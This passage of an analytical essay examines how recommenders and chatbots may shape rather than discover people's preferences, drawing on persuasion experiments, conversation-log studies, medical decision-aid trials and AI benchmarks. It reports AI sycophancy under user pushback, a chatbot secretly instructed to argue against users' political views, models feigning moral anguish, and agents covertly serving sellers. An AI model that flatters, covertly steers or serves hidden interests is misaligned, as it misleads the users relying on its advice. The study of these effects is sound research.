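This is closer to a change in preference than a higher price for one song is, because it affects how people weigh a feature across many products. If Ana's system asked her about freedom but not about pay, it might raise her weight on freedom from 1.2 to 2.2, which is enough to reverse her choice. It could do this without recommending a job or telling her anything false. The questions might only remind her of something she already cared about, but different questions would have reminded her of something else.

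### How biased ratings make a system look accurate

Developers often use people's ratings both to train a recommender and to check its accuracy. If predictions influence the ratings, both uses go wrong.

Suppose Ana would give a certain kind of programme three stars if she saw no prediction, and any prediction she sees pulls her rating 40% of the way towards it. The system predicts four stars, so she gives 3.4. The developers record an error of 0.6, although the prediction was a full star too high. If the system then predicts 3.4 for the next programme of this kind, she gives it 3.16, and the original mistake gradually shrinks as this repeats.

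A bias does not fade if the system adds it every time. For example, a shop that wants to sell more might always display half a star more than Ana's last rating suggests.

| Round | Prediction shown | Ana's rating | Error the developers record | Real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3.70 | 3.28 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 3.78 | 3.31 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Eventually | 3.83 | 3.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

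The real error grows from 0.50 to 0.83 stars, but the recorded error never exceeds the half star that the shop adds. The developers would miss the other third of a star, because Ana's own ratings have risen by that amount. They could find it by collecting ratings from people who had not seen a prediction.

The 40% figure is invented. The experiments show that predictions shift people's ratings toward the predicted ones, but they don't establish how far this bias builds up in a working service. The Carlson School describes the same process in music recommendation and warns that people may end up with playlists of songs they would not have liked had they first heard them offline.

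### Following a chatbot's advice

Unlike a star rating, a chatbot can give reasons, answer objections and return to the subject the next day. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues report a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter such as their health or career with the language model GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked two weeks after the conversation, and the figure was 60% for serious problems and high-stakes advice. Following the advice did not improve people's well-being.

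These figures are high, but they don't show how many decisions the chatbot changed. Someone who was already planning to see a doctor would count as following advice to see one. People may also have exaggerated how closely they followed the advice. Assigning recommendations at random would show their effect on choices, but it raises ethical difficulties when the problem is serious.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind analysed data from 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had no information about the user, another had a memory of earlier conversations, and a third had a summary of a long questionnaire the user had filled in.

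After the first day, people were less willing to take advice from either personalised version than from the ordinary one, by about 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it presumptuous when a machine seems to know them too soon. But on the first day the version with a memory had nothing to remember and differed from the ordinary version only in its instructions, so the way it talked may have put people off.

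Willingness to take advice then rose in all three groups. It rose fastest in the questionnaire group, which had closed about half the gap by the fifth day. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the experiment can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering the same questions every day.

The participants also finished the week more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Those in the ordinary and memory groups had become less comfortable asking people during the week. If this change lasts outside an experiment, someone like Ana would hear fewer opinions that might correct a bad recommendation.

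### What conversation logs can show

Logs of real conversations cover far more people than experiments do. In *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic-led study, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Among other things, they looked for people who handed value judgements or important personal decisions to the chatbot. Some users asked it whether they or their partners were in the wrong and accepted its verdict. Others asked it to write messages to their partners and apparently sent them unchanged.

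Severe cases of each kind occurred in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were much higher for personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured this potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does next. They found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in a sample of that size. Some of these people had sent a message Claude wrote and later regretted sending it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear case of someone adopting a value judgement that was not their own.

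Sharma and colleagues recognise that this zero is weak evidence. A case counted only if the user noticed the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. If a recommendation had been self-confirming, the user would have had no regret to express and might have thanked the chatbot. Logs can therefore reveal some advice that clashed with a settled preference, but they are nearly useless for detecting advice that created a new one.

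The study's definition of harm is also hard to apply when a person has not yet formed a preference. Sharma and colleagues call a value judgement inauthentic if it departs from the person's own values, which they think each person has to discover. If Ana does not yet prefer either job, the chatbot's verdict has no preference to depart from. Her broader values might rule out some verdicts, but they may allow either job.

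Users gave a thumbs-up to the conversations with moderate or severe risk more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes gave higher scores to answers with a greater potential for disempowerment. A developer who trained a chatbot on such approval could end up rewarding it for making people's decisions for them. But the approval might be sincere, since some people want to be told what to do.

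Users influence chatbots too. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic found that Claude was excessively agreeable in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. Suppose Ana leans towards the well-paid job and objects when Claude recommends the freer one. If Claude then changes its answer, she may mistake her own opinion for a second one. Anthropic later trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship problems of this kind, and it was excessively agreeable about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6.

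Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. They don't include what the same person would have decided without it.

### Hidden steering and open persuasion

A field experiment can supply that comparison. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three American states. After people had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot. Some of these participants then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against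 their view.

The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as if it were a referendum. Eight weeks of hidden arguments shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while one open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

The hidden steering rarely had an opportunity to work. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered universal basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. When the chatbot raised the subject, it wrote about 54 words on it per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations gave the chatbot more openings to raise the subject saw more of the arguments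 but were no more persuaded.

Participants in the hidden group were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. This is encouraging, but the experiment does not show that secrecy weakens persuasion, because the open conversation was longer and more focused, and the researchers measured its effect straight afterwards.

Ana's situation partly resembles that of both groups. She raises the subject herself, but she may not know that her system's advice is slanted. A smaller experiment that Velez and colleagues ran before their main study matches her situation more closely. They rewarded participants for discussing social media with the chatbot, which presented it favourably to some and gave others a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the hidden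 arguments about basic income.

Other experiments confirm that chatbots can be very persuasive once a conversation has started. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers over 18,978 conversations and found the AI systems reliably more persuasive. The AI systems were also nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations to a charity. This shows a change in behavior, although giving once does not show that someone has become more generous.

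In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that this persuasive power has not shown up outside such studies. The results on hidden steering suggest that this is partly because people seldom talk to chatbots about politics in the way these experiments require. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude. People ask for personal guidance far more often, so the lack of visible political persuasion is little reassurance that chatbots don't sway career choices, where people start the conversation and ask for a recommendation.

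### How long the change lasts

Most of the evidence on recommendations concerns ratings and prices that people gave within minutes of seeing a recommendation. There is less evidence on choices, and some of it is self-reported. Only a few of the experiments checked whether an attitude lasted.

Three weeks after the conversations about social media, the difference between the groups was 0.101 standard deviations, about 60% of its initial size. The effect lasted longer than that of the swapped faces, which disappeared within two weeks. This may be because participants in the conversations heard arguments they could remember, while those shown swapped faces had only a mistaken belief about their own choice.

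*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a different kind of lasting change. In the experiment, a chatbot was told to strengthen some people's political views and weaken other people's. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but did not increase it. If the same is true of personal decisions, an adviser may find it easier to unsettle a preference than to create one. Ana could arrive fairly sure that she wanted the freer job and leave undecided, as the argument assumes she was from the start.

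None of this shows that a recommendation can give someone a lasting preference about her own life. Political attitudes are an imperfect substitute, because people rarely have to live with the results of their survey answers. To test for a lasting preference, researchers would have to ask people about their decision again months later, in different words, once the adviser was no longer involved. Even then, someone who had followed advice to take a job would have spent those months in it, and that experience might explain her preference better than the conversation with the adviser.

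### Friends, doctors and shops

Defenders of these systems can reply that people have always formed preferences with help. Friends talk each other into jobs, doctors stress some risks over others, and shop assistants praise whatever they need to sell. If Ana may take a friend's advice while she is still undecided, a machine's advice can't be objectionable merely because it influences her.

Some evidence suggests that a chatbot's influence on Ana may be much like that of a very well-informed friend with unlimited time. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's persuasive advantage came largely from producing more information more quickly. When they limited the AI to human speed and message length, experts who had practised against it could match it.

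The difference is clearer when many people use the same adviser. Suppose 1,000 graduates have Ana's two offers and are as suggestible as she was in the earlier example, so 80% prefer the well-paid job if their adviser recommends it and 30% do if the adviser recommends the other. If each asks a friend, and half the friends recommend each job, 550 graduates will prefer the well-paid one. If they all ask a system that recommends the well-paid job, 800 will. The system influences each graduate no more than a friend would, but it has a larger overall effect because it recommends the same job to everyone, while the friends' recommendations partly cancel out.

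A company can also use one new instruction to change the advice all these people receive. Velez and colleagues point out that this makes the change easier to detect, since outsiders can ask a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and compare its answers. They could not audit the advice of 1,000 friends that way. But an audit would not help much if the answers had been slanted from the start and nobody agreed on what a neutral answer would be.

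The added effect of personalisation is less clear. Akbulut and colleagues describe earlier research in which tailoring political arguments to a person's background made little difference, and other work in which messages matched to someone's personality were more persuasive. In their own experiment, personalisation made people less receptive at first. So far, there is better evidence that plentiful information persuades people than that personal data does, though it is reasonable to fear that a system will persuade Ana because it knows her so well.

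Advisers also differ in whose interests they serve. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Double Agents* describes shopping agents that help buyers while also working for sellers. Shop assistants do this too, but customers usually know it and allow for it. Doctors have great influence over patients, which is one reason medicine has rules about consent and conflicts of interest. Ana will find it harder to make allowances for a system if she can't tell whether an employer has paid for its ranking.

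Friends also tend to learn how their advice turned out. If a friend talked Ana into the freer job and she was miserable by March, the friend would probably hear about it and might advise the next person differently. The chatbot's developers might learn of it only if she came back and told the chatbot.

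## Trials and tests of helping people form a preference

Ana's system could help her work out what she wants from a job instead of naming one. It might ask what matters to her, describe a typical week in each job or explain how the pensions work, and then leave the decision to her. If people form part of their preference while deliberating, this kind of help seems to suit them better than a guess at what they will end up preferring. Medical researchers have tested similar help on more than 100,000 people. Tests of AI systems that offer it are newer, and most use simulated people.

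### What a patient does with a decision aid

A decision aid is a pamphlet, video or website for a patient who has to choose a treatment or decide whether to have a screening test. Unlike a patient preference predictor, it is for someone who can still decide. It describes the options, gives evidence about their benefits and harms, and helps the patient work out which features matter most to her. Researchers call this last step values clarification, and many aids include an exercise for it.

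Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, tested two such exercises on 282 people in the Netherlands who had experience of other cancers and imagined having early-stage lung cancer. In the more elaborate version, a patient goes through these steps:

1. She reads that surgery and precisely targeted radiotherapy offer about the same chance of survival.
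2. She reads what each treatment involves, how it would affect her daily life and what could go wrong.
3. She compares two imaginary treatments. One might have severe side effects but make it very likely that the cancer is gone, while the other has almost no side effects but a less certain result. She marks on a nine-point scale how strongly she prefers one of them.
4. She does this for 12 pairs. The program uses her earlier answers to find pairs that she should find about equally attractive, because those reveal most about her priorities.
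5. The program shows her which features mattered most in her answers.

In the simpler version, she ranks six features of the treatments by importance. In other exercises, patients divide a budget of points among the features, list pros and cons, or read about several people's decisions and pick the person most like themselves.

The exercise researchers have tested most often is multicriteria decision analysis, which closely resembles a preference model. The patient rates how much each feature matters to her, and a program calculates which option best fits her ratings. The weights come from these ratings instead of her past choices, but the program still gives each option a score, as a preference model does.

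### What the trials found

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review by the medical research organisation Cochrane, combines 209 trials with 107,698 participants. The trials covered 71 decisions, such as whether to have a joint replaced or be screened for cancer. They compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

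| What researchers measured | Result with a decision aid |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the options | 11.9 points higher out of 100 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as many people |
| Indecision about personal values | 7.9 points lower out of 100 |
| Choice that matched the person's informed values | 1.75 times as many people |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 28% fewer people |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference |

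The reviewers considered the evidence on whether choices matched patients' informed values moderately certain, and the rest of the evidence highly certain. If 40 in 100 patients would make a matching choice under usual care, 70 would with a decision aid.

The gain in knowledge is valuable whatever one's view of preferences. Some patients are undecided only because they don't know how likely a side effect is, and the facts may be enough for them to decide. But these trials tested each aid as a whole, so they can't show how much the values exercises contributed.

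*Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) tried to isolate that contribution by reviewing trials of 43 exercises. The exercises reduced the share of people whose choice conflicted with their stated values by 4 percentage points compared with no explicit exercise. They also reduced decisional conflict, the feeling of being unsure, uninformed or unclear about one's values, by 0.20 standard deviations. These effects are small, which suggests that much of an aid's benefit comes from its information, though the two reviews measured the match between values and choices differently.

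### A match with which values?

Researchers who want to know whether a choice matches a patient's values usually ask her what she values, often during the exercise or shortly afterwards. This is reasonable if her values were settled beforehand. A patient who wants above all to avoid surgery, but agrees to an operation because she misunderstands the options, has made a mistake that a good decision aid should prevent.

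If an exercise meant to identify a person's values helps to create them, a match between those values and her choice shows only that two of her recent answers agree. Suppose Ana uses a program that asks her to rate the importance of pay and freedom out of ten. She gives pay 8 and freedom 7, the program ranks the well-paid job first, and she takes it. If she had argued with her manager that morning, she might have rated freedom 9, and the program would have ranked the freer job first. If she had then taken that job, her choice would have matched her values just as well. Every participant in a trial could therefore show a perfect match even if none of them had a preference beforehand.

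Witteman and colleagues found that multicriteria decision analysis produced better matches between what matters to people and what they choose than other exercises did, but they warn that this may be because the method resembles the measure of success. A program using this method shows people which option fits their ratings, and researchers then check whether people chose an option that fits those ratings. Witteman and colleagues also mention a dispute about whether anyone can measure what matters to people and compare it with what they choose.

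There is some evidence that exercises meant to record people's values also affect those values. *A comparison of US and Australian men's values and preferences* describes a trial in which men considered four features of prostate cancer screening: the chances of being diagnosed, dying from the disease, needing a biopsy, and becoming impotent or incontinent. They then said which one mattered most. According to Witteman and colleagues, men who had rated and ranked the features gave more importance to the risk of dying than men who had done no exercise. Men who had chosen between imaginary screening options were slightly less likely to put that risk first. Neither exercise changed how many men intended to be screened, so perhaps their intentions were more settled than their reasons.

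In the lung cancer experiment, the exercise affected which treatment people leaned towards, even though it didn't recommend a treatment or give any new facts about them. Everyone read the same information. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average leaning of people who compared the 12 pairs differed by about 1.2 points from that of people who did no exercise. It differed by almost as much from that of people who ranked six features, though that result only just reached statistical significance.

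Comparing the pairs also more than doubled the odds that someone's preferred treatment matched their values, but it did not make people feel clearer about those values. Yılmaz and colleagues suggest that the matching may be a better guide to how clear people really were than how clear they felt. A simpler explanation for the matching is that people had in effect compared the two treatments 12 times before anyone asked which they preferred, because one imaginary treatment in every pair stood for radiotherapy and the other for surgery, though neither had a label. The researchers also added the measure of matching after collecting the data, and based it only on the feature that seemed most important to each person.

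Feeling clear about one's values is no better as a test. In the lung cancer experiment, people who did no exercise scored 82 out of 100 for clarity about their values, and Yılmaz and colleagues think some may have mistaken having read about the options for knowing what they wanted. Nelson, Han and colleagues question in *Rethinking the objectives of decision aids* whether clearer values and less conflict are appropriate tests of a decision aid. If a patient's options are on a par, some conflict seems fitting, and an aid that removed it might have hidden what made the choice hard.

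Regret is at least measured after the decision. But the usual questionnaire includes a question about whether the person would make the same choice again, and Thomas would say yes whichever way his doctor had advised him. Low regret therefore can't show that an aid helped him discover anything. Trials have found no clear difference in regret between decision aids and usual care, which is reassuring mainly about patients who had a settled preference that an aid might have overridden.

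Health outcomes could provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's agreement, if researchers measured the outcomes each patient had said she cared about. NZ Doctor's summary of the Cochrane review reports that none of the 209 trials did this. Even that check would be incomplete, because each patient's results would be judged by whatever she came to care about during the exercise, such as mobility or avoiding pain.

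In a better test, researchers would randomly assign patients to one of two fair exercises, give everyone the same facts, and compare the proportions choosing each treatment. If the proportions were the same, this would be some evidence that the exercises helped patients discover preferences. If they differed, at least one exercise would be influencing the choices, and measuring how well choices matched preferences would not show which result was right.

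### Questions, examples and explanations

Most AI systems that help people choose rely on asking them questions. Saracay and colleagues argue that this fails when people don't know enough to answer. Someone buying her first hiking boots can give her size and budget, but she can't say how deep the tread should be if she has never thought about tread.

CoPref, a model of a shopper, uses a distinction from economics to sort a product's features by the help a person needs to form a preference about them.

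| Kind of feature | Example | What helps the shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Search feature | Price or size | A question |
| Experience feature | A style she must see to judge | Examples |
| Credence feature | Viscose or lyocell fabric | A technical explanation |

The categories depend on the shopper as well as the product. A tailor could answer a question about viscose at once.

Saracay and colleagues tested ways of helping people form preferences by asking 25 participants to imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as neckline and material, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation.

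These figures show that examples and explanations help people answer, but not that the answers last or would have been the same after different examples. The researchers counted any preference a participant typed, but people can answer even when something irrelevant influences them, as the students did when their social security numbers affected what they would pay for wine. The study also had no group who heard the question twice without help, so some participants might have answered the second time anyway.

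### Simulated shoppers who already have a target

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent can help a simulated shopper in this way. CoShop has 100 shoppers each for clothes, films and books. Each shopper has a target item, taken from a real person's purchases or ratings, but at first knows only a few of the features she wants. The agent talks to her for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of tens of thousands of items and recommends five. The agent succeeds only if the target is among the five and the shopper has learned enough to pick it.

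Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences at the start. When it had to help the shopper develop those preferences in conversation, she ended up with the target only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models exceeded 56% in any category. All five are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

The models failed for several reasons:

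- None of them volunteered technical explanations, so shoppers never formed preferences about the features that needed one.
- When they showed examples, they often described only the features the shopper had already mentioned.
- GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and a fifth of its questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said clearly.

When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of its examples with complete ones, its average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. In another test, they gave shoppers complete descriptions of the five recommended items and full knowledge of their own preferences. These shoppers picked the target more often than the agents had ranked it first. This supports leaving the final choice to a person who understands the options, at least when there is a right answer.

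In CoShop, a simulated shopper's preferences always match her target and never change. If the target is a blue sweater, showing her ten green ones cannot make her want green. A real shopper might come to like one of the green sweaters and be just as happy with it. CoShop therefore can't detect whether a model steers shoppers toward new preferences, and the low scores show that the models struggled even with the easier problem of helping people discover preferences they already have.

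### Preferences that appear or change on the way

*ACCORD* (2026) is a benchmark with 100 shopping and 100 travel tasks in which simulated users have several kinds of preference. Some are firm but unstated, and others are flexible. Some cannot be met, so the agent has to negotiate an alternative. Others are "triggered", meaning that the user forms them only when the agent mentions something relevant. For example, a runner might have no view about carbon-fibre plates until the agent shows her a shoe that has them.

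The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all of a user's preferences in at most 29% of the shopping tasks and 21% of the travel tasks. In shopping, the models did worst on triggered preferences, scoring between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 on firm preferences that the user had not stated. Telling the models to consider at each step what they did not know about the user did not consistently improve their results.

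The benchmark's developers write a triggered preference into the user's instructions before the conversation starts, although it looks like a constructed one. In the travel tasks, they make sure the correct booking satisfies it and the three closest alternatives don't, so learning about a new feature always brings the user closer to the right answer. In a real shop, mentioning carbon-fibre plates might persuade a runner to buy expensive shoes she has no use for.

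*HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether a model can track a user's changing preferences. After reading a long history of conversations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified the user's current preference 28.5% of the time and chose an outdated one 29.5% of the time. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did better, with 63.5% and 19.5%. Neither model improved when given a much shorter record that implied the change, so the length of the history was probably not the main difficulty. But the developers update the simulated user's preferences before generating a conversation, so the assistant's words don't cause the change. The benchmark therefore tests whether assistants keep up with people's preferences, not whether they influence them. Ana's system would need to keep up in this way if she came to care more about freedom.

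### Training a model to help people decide

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, trained two small language models to help people work out what they want. In their example, someone asks for a personal essay and dislikes the first draft but can't say why. She finds one version too intimate and the next too distant, and only then realises that she wants an essay that is revealing but emotionally restrained.

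The simulated users have a tree of wishes that runs from vague to specific. A user might start out wanting a poem about an animal, then realise she wants it to be about a pet, and then about a cat. She can't ask for a cat until the model has mentioned or shown one, or has offered enough similar things to give her the idea. During training, the model earns a point for each wish the user discovers and loses up to a point for long replies. The models learned to offer several options while the user was vague and to refine one draft when she became more specific.

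In a study with 75 people, 84% of those who used the trained model rated the conversation at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model. If the groups were equal in size, that is a difference of one person. Some participants said the trained model "knew my needs" or had anticipated their thoughts. It may have, but people would say the same if the model's suggestion had created the wish it seemed to anticipate.

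Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model discovery, and that an assistant would have more influence over users who had no initial direction. This limitation affects the reward as well as the test. In the simulation, a model earns points only by uncovering wishes already in the tree. If developers rewarded a model whenever a real person became more specific, it could earn points by talking her into something.

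The researchers also read all 75 conversations and found that only four people had clearly reversed a preference. This lends some support to one of their assumptions, that people seldom give up a wish once they have found it. But someone can consistently follow suggestions toward a preference they had no leaning toward at the start.

### Reflective dialogue

Another approach is to ask people to think about their reasons. In Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, 21 people taught a system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. They watched a computer character collect apples in a small orchard that it shared with others, and the dialogue went as follows:

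1. The person comments on several different examples of the character's behaviour.
2. A language model guesses which features the person is using to judge them, such as whether the character stays on its own land, and suggests others to consider.
3. The person says whether those features matter and why, and can go back and revise the earlier comments.
4. The system asks about the example it finds hardest to classify.
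5. A language model reads the whole dialogue and predicts how the person would judge new examples.

Adjusted for how common each judgement was, the predictions were 68% accurate, compared with 59% for a similar system without the reflective steps. In a second study, in which nine people judged what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident, the figures were 65% and 53%.

Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps people communicate their preferences. But participants judged the new examples after the dialogue, and some said in interviews that the system's suggestions had changed their minds. The researchers write that its ideas "actively shaped" people's definitions of respect. If the system suggested that picking up litter was respectful and a participant adopted the idea, a model given the dialogue could predict her later judgements better than one without it. The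 gain in accuracy could therefore come partly from learning what people thought and partly from changing it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the same ambiguity in forecasts that influence their own outcomes.

To separate the two, researchers could have people judge some examples before the dialogue as well as after it, and could vary the suggestions at random. If people went on to care about whichever consideration they had heard about, such as litter or waiting one's turn, the dialogue would be constructing their definitions. It could still be useful, since a person may be glad to learn of a consideration she had missed and may be able to defend her new definition. But it would be wrong to say that the system had merely found out what she had always meant by respect.

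### Does explaining steer less than recommending?

The easiest way to compare how much different kinds of help steer people is to slant each kind in both directions and measure the gap between the resulting preferences. For suggestible Ana, the two recommendations produced a gap of 50 percentage points in her chance of preferring the well-paid job. Suppose the system instead showed her examples of people who had done well either in secure jobs or in jobs with more freedom. If her chance of preferring the well-paid job was 65% after the first set and 45% after the second, the gap would be 20 points, so the examples would steer her less than the recommendations. None of the decision-aid trials or AI tests above made this comparison, so they don't show which kind of help steers more.

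There are good reasons to expect explanations to do better than bare recommendations. Ana can check an explanation of the freer firm's pension and use it to argue with the system, but a recommendation alone gives her nothing to check. A helper can also give the case for both jobs, which a system that names only one can't do. The Cochrane review found a shift across 21 trials towards patients taking part in their own decisions, which is some evidence that this kind of help leaves people more in charge.

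But a helper has to leave things out, because no shopper wants to hear about all 77 features of the clothes in CoShop. Häubl and Murray found that a shopping agent could make shoppers give a feature more weight just by asking about it. The lung cancer exercise shifted people's leanings without recommending anything. If a system recommends the well-paid job, Ana can see which way it is steering her and allow for that, but she may not notice the steering if it instead explains the salary in detail and never mentions the hours.

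Decision aids have an advantage over chatbots here because their contents are fixed. Doctors, patients and researchers agreed on the features in the lung cancer aid beforehand, and anyone can inspect the list. Witteman and colleagues warn that a fixed list may omit what matters most to a particular patient. A chatbot can ask her what matters to her, but it also makes a new selection of features in every conversation, so an unfair pattern might show up only when someone compared thousands of conversations.

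Helping people form a preference can also become recommending an option, as when a program shows a patient which treatment best fits her ratings. Yılmaz and colleagues chose not to show people this kind of feedback because they thought it might steer them too much. Yet earlier studies had found that it was an important feature of the more effective exercises, and participants in head-to-head trials preferred exercises that included it. The patient can at least see the ratings behind the result and change them, which Ana can't do with weights that a system has inferred from her past.

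## What an advisory system should say when a preference is unsettled

Before Ana's system recommends a job, it needs some idea of whether she already prefers one. Her past choices aren't enough to tell, but the system can ask her questions, and some questions are better than others at revealing whether she has a preference.

### Checking for a settled preference

The easiest check is to ask Ana again later, with the jobs reworded and reordered, as Ghafouri and colleagues propose for people who rate chatbot answers. If she names the same job each time, that is fair evidence that her preference is settled, though she may only be repeating her earlier answer from memory.

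The system could also turn the small-improvement test into two questions. How much more would the well-paid job have to pay for Ana to take it without hesitation? How much less would it have to pay for her to take the freer job without hesitation? If she answers $6,000 more and $4,000 less, no salary within that $10,000 range would settle her choice. Almost any change in salary would settle it if she thought the jobs equally good.

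A wide range may only mean that she lacks information, so the system should also ask what she would like to find out. Suppose she wants to know how often the demanding manager keeps people late. If the range shrinks to $2,000 once she knows, her difficulty came mainly from not knowing that. If it is still $10,000 when she has run out of questions, more facts probably won't help.

These questions avoid a problem that the philosopher Kangyu Wang raises in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. Developers could add an "incommensurable" box to the surveys they use to train models, but few people would know when to tick it instead of "equal" or "unsure". Ana can say whether a raise would change her mind without knowing what "incommensurable" means.

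Asking a chatbot whether a choice is hard is less reliable. Harvard's Ash Center describes a study in which AI models voiced anguish over moral dilemmas but then chose very consistently, whereas undecided people in earlier research had chosen roughly at random. The researchers call the models' behaviour "shedding crocodile tears". These expressions of anguish could also win the models trust they have not earned. As Wang points out, we would be suspicious of anyone who found it easy to choose between fighting the Nazis and looking after his mother, a choice one of Jean-Paul Sartre's students faced.

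### Three models instead of one

Wang suggests detecting hard choices with an ensemble, a set of models that work on the same question. Each model represents a reasonable way to weigh a person's aims, and the system names a best option only if all the models agree, whereas most ensembles take a vote. The idea comes from Hájek and Rabinowicz's permissible rankings, and their four-job example shows why a majority would not be enough.

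The well-paid job (A) scores 8 out of 10 for pay and 5 for freedom, and the freer job (B) scores 5 for pay and 8 for freedom. Each of the three models takes a weighted average of a job's two scores, with a weight of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 on pay and the rest on freedom. Then the firm offering A adds $1,000 a year, which raises A's pay score to 8.3.

| Weight on pay | A | B | Verdict | A with the raise | Verdict with the raise |
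|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.20 | 6.80 | B | 6.32 | B |
| 0.5 | 6.50 | 6.50 | Tie | 6.65 | A |
| 0.6 | 6.80 | 6.20 | A | 6.98 | A |

A system that used only the middle model would now tell Ana to take A, so $1,000 would have determined her choice of career. The three models still disagree, so a system that used all of them would report a hard choice. All three would favour A only if its pay score rose above 9.5.

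The ensemble can also rule out jobs that a simpler method would keep. Ana's third offer is worse than A and B on both pay and freedom, but suppose she had a fourth that scored 8.1 for pay and 1 for freedom. The fourth pays slightly better than A, so neither A nor B beats it on both counts. But no model scores it above 5.26, and every model scores A and B at least 6.2.

Whether the models agree depends on the range of weights the developers use. If they used only weights from 0.52 to 0.6, every model would favour A and the choice would look easy. If they used weights from 0.1 to 0.9, the models would disagree even if A scored a perfect 10 for pay. Wang wants the range to reflect permissible trade-offs, so somebody has to work out which trade-offs are permissible.

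Training each model on a different part of Ana's record could make the models disagree merely because each had too little data. Wang distinguishes the ensemble from such methods, which assume that one correct set of weights exists and that nobody knows it yet. Ana's answers about salary are a better source for the weights. If each $1,000 is worth 0.3 points, a weight on pay of about 0.38 would make A tie with B after a $6,000 raise, and a weight of about 0.63 would make them tie after a $4,000 cut. Her two answers therefore give a range of about 0.38 to 0.63.

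The system also needs Ana's help to set the scores. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023), writing about robots, argue that distances between descriptive features may be a poor guide to differences in value. The system can calculate the gap between two salaries from the contracts, but how much better the higher one is for Ana depends on things like her debts and plans.

Wang has not tested the ensemble and intends it for machines that make decisions themselves, such as driving systems. It seems easier to use in an advisory system. If the models wrongly flag Ana's choice as hard, she loses a few minutes answering questions, whereas a car that stopped to ask could cause an accident.

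### From ruling out to recommending

Once the system has some idea of how settled Ana's preference is, it can choose how strongly to advise her. The table lists the options from the weakest advice to the strongest.

| Advice | What the system could tell Ana | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling out | Decline the third offer | That she wants more pay and more freedom |
| Conditional advice | Take A if pay matters more to you, B if freedom does | How each job scores on each feature |
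| Shortlist | A and B are both reasonable | Which trade-offs are reasonable for her |
| Forecast | Most people with records like yours take A | What those people chose |
| Recommendation | Take A | That A is better for her, or another good reason to name one job |

An adviser can rule out the third offer even if she has no preference between A and B, because it (unlike the imagined fourth offer) pays less and gives her less freedom than either. Wang describes a study that ruled out policies for American liver transplants in the same way. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for distributing livers and recorded deaths, differences in access between regions and transport distances. They identified the rules that another rule beat, and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

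Conditional advice gives Ana more information, and it stays true whichever preference she forms because it describes only the jobs. Advice like "take A if pay deserves more than half the weight" is hard to apply, since few people know their weights. But at the rate above, A's 3-point lead on pay is worth $10,000 a year, so the system can say that B makes sense if choosing her own projects is worth more than that to her. After the raise, the threshold is $11,000.

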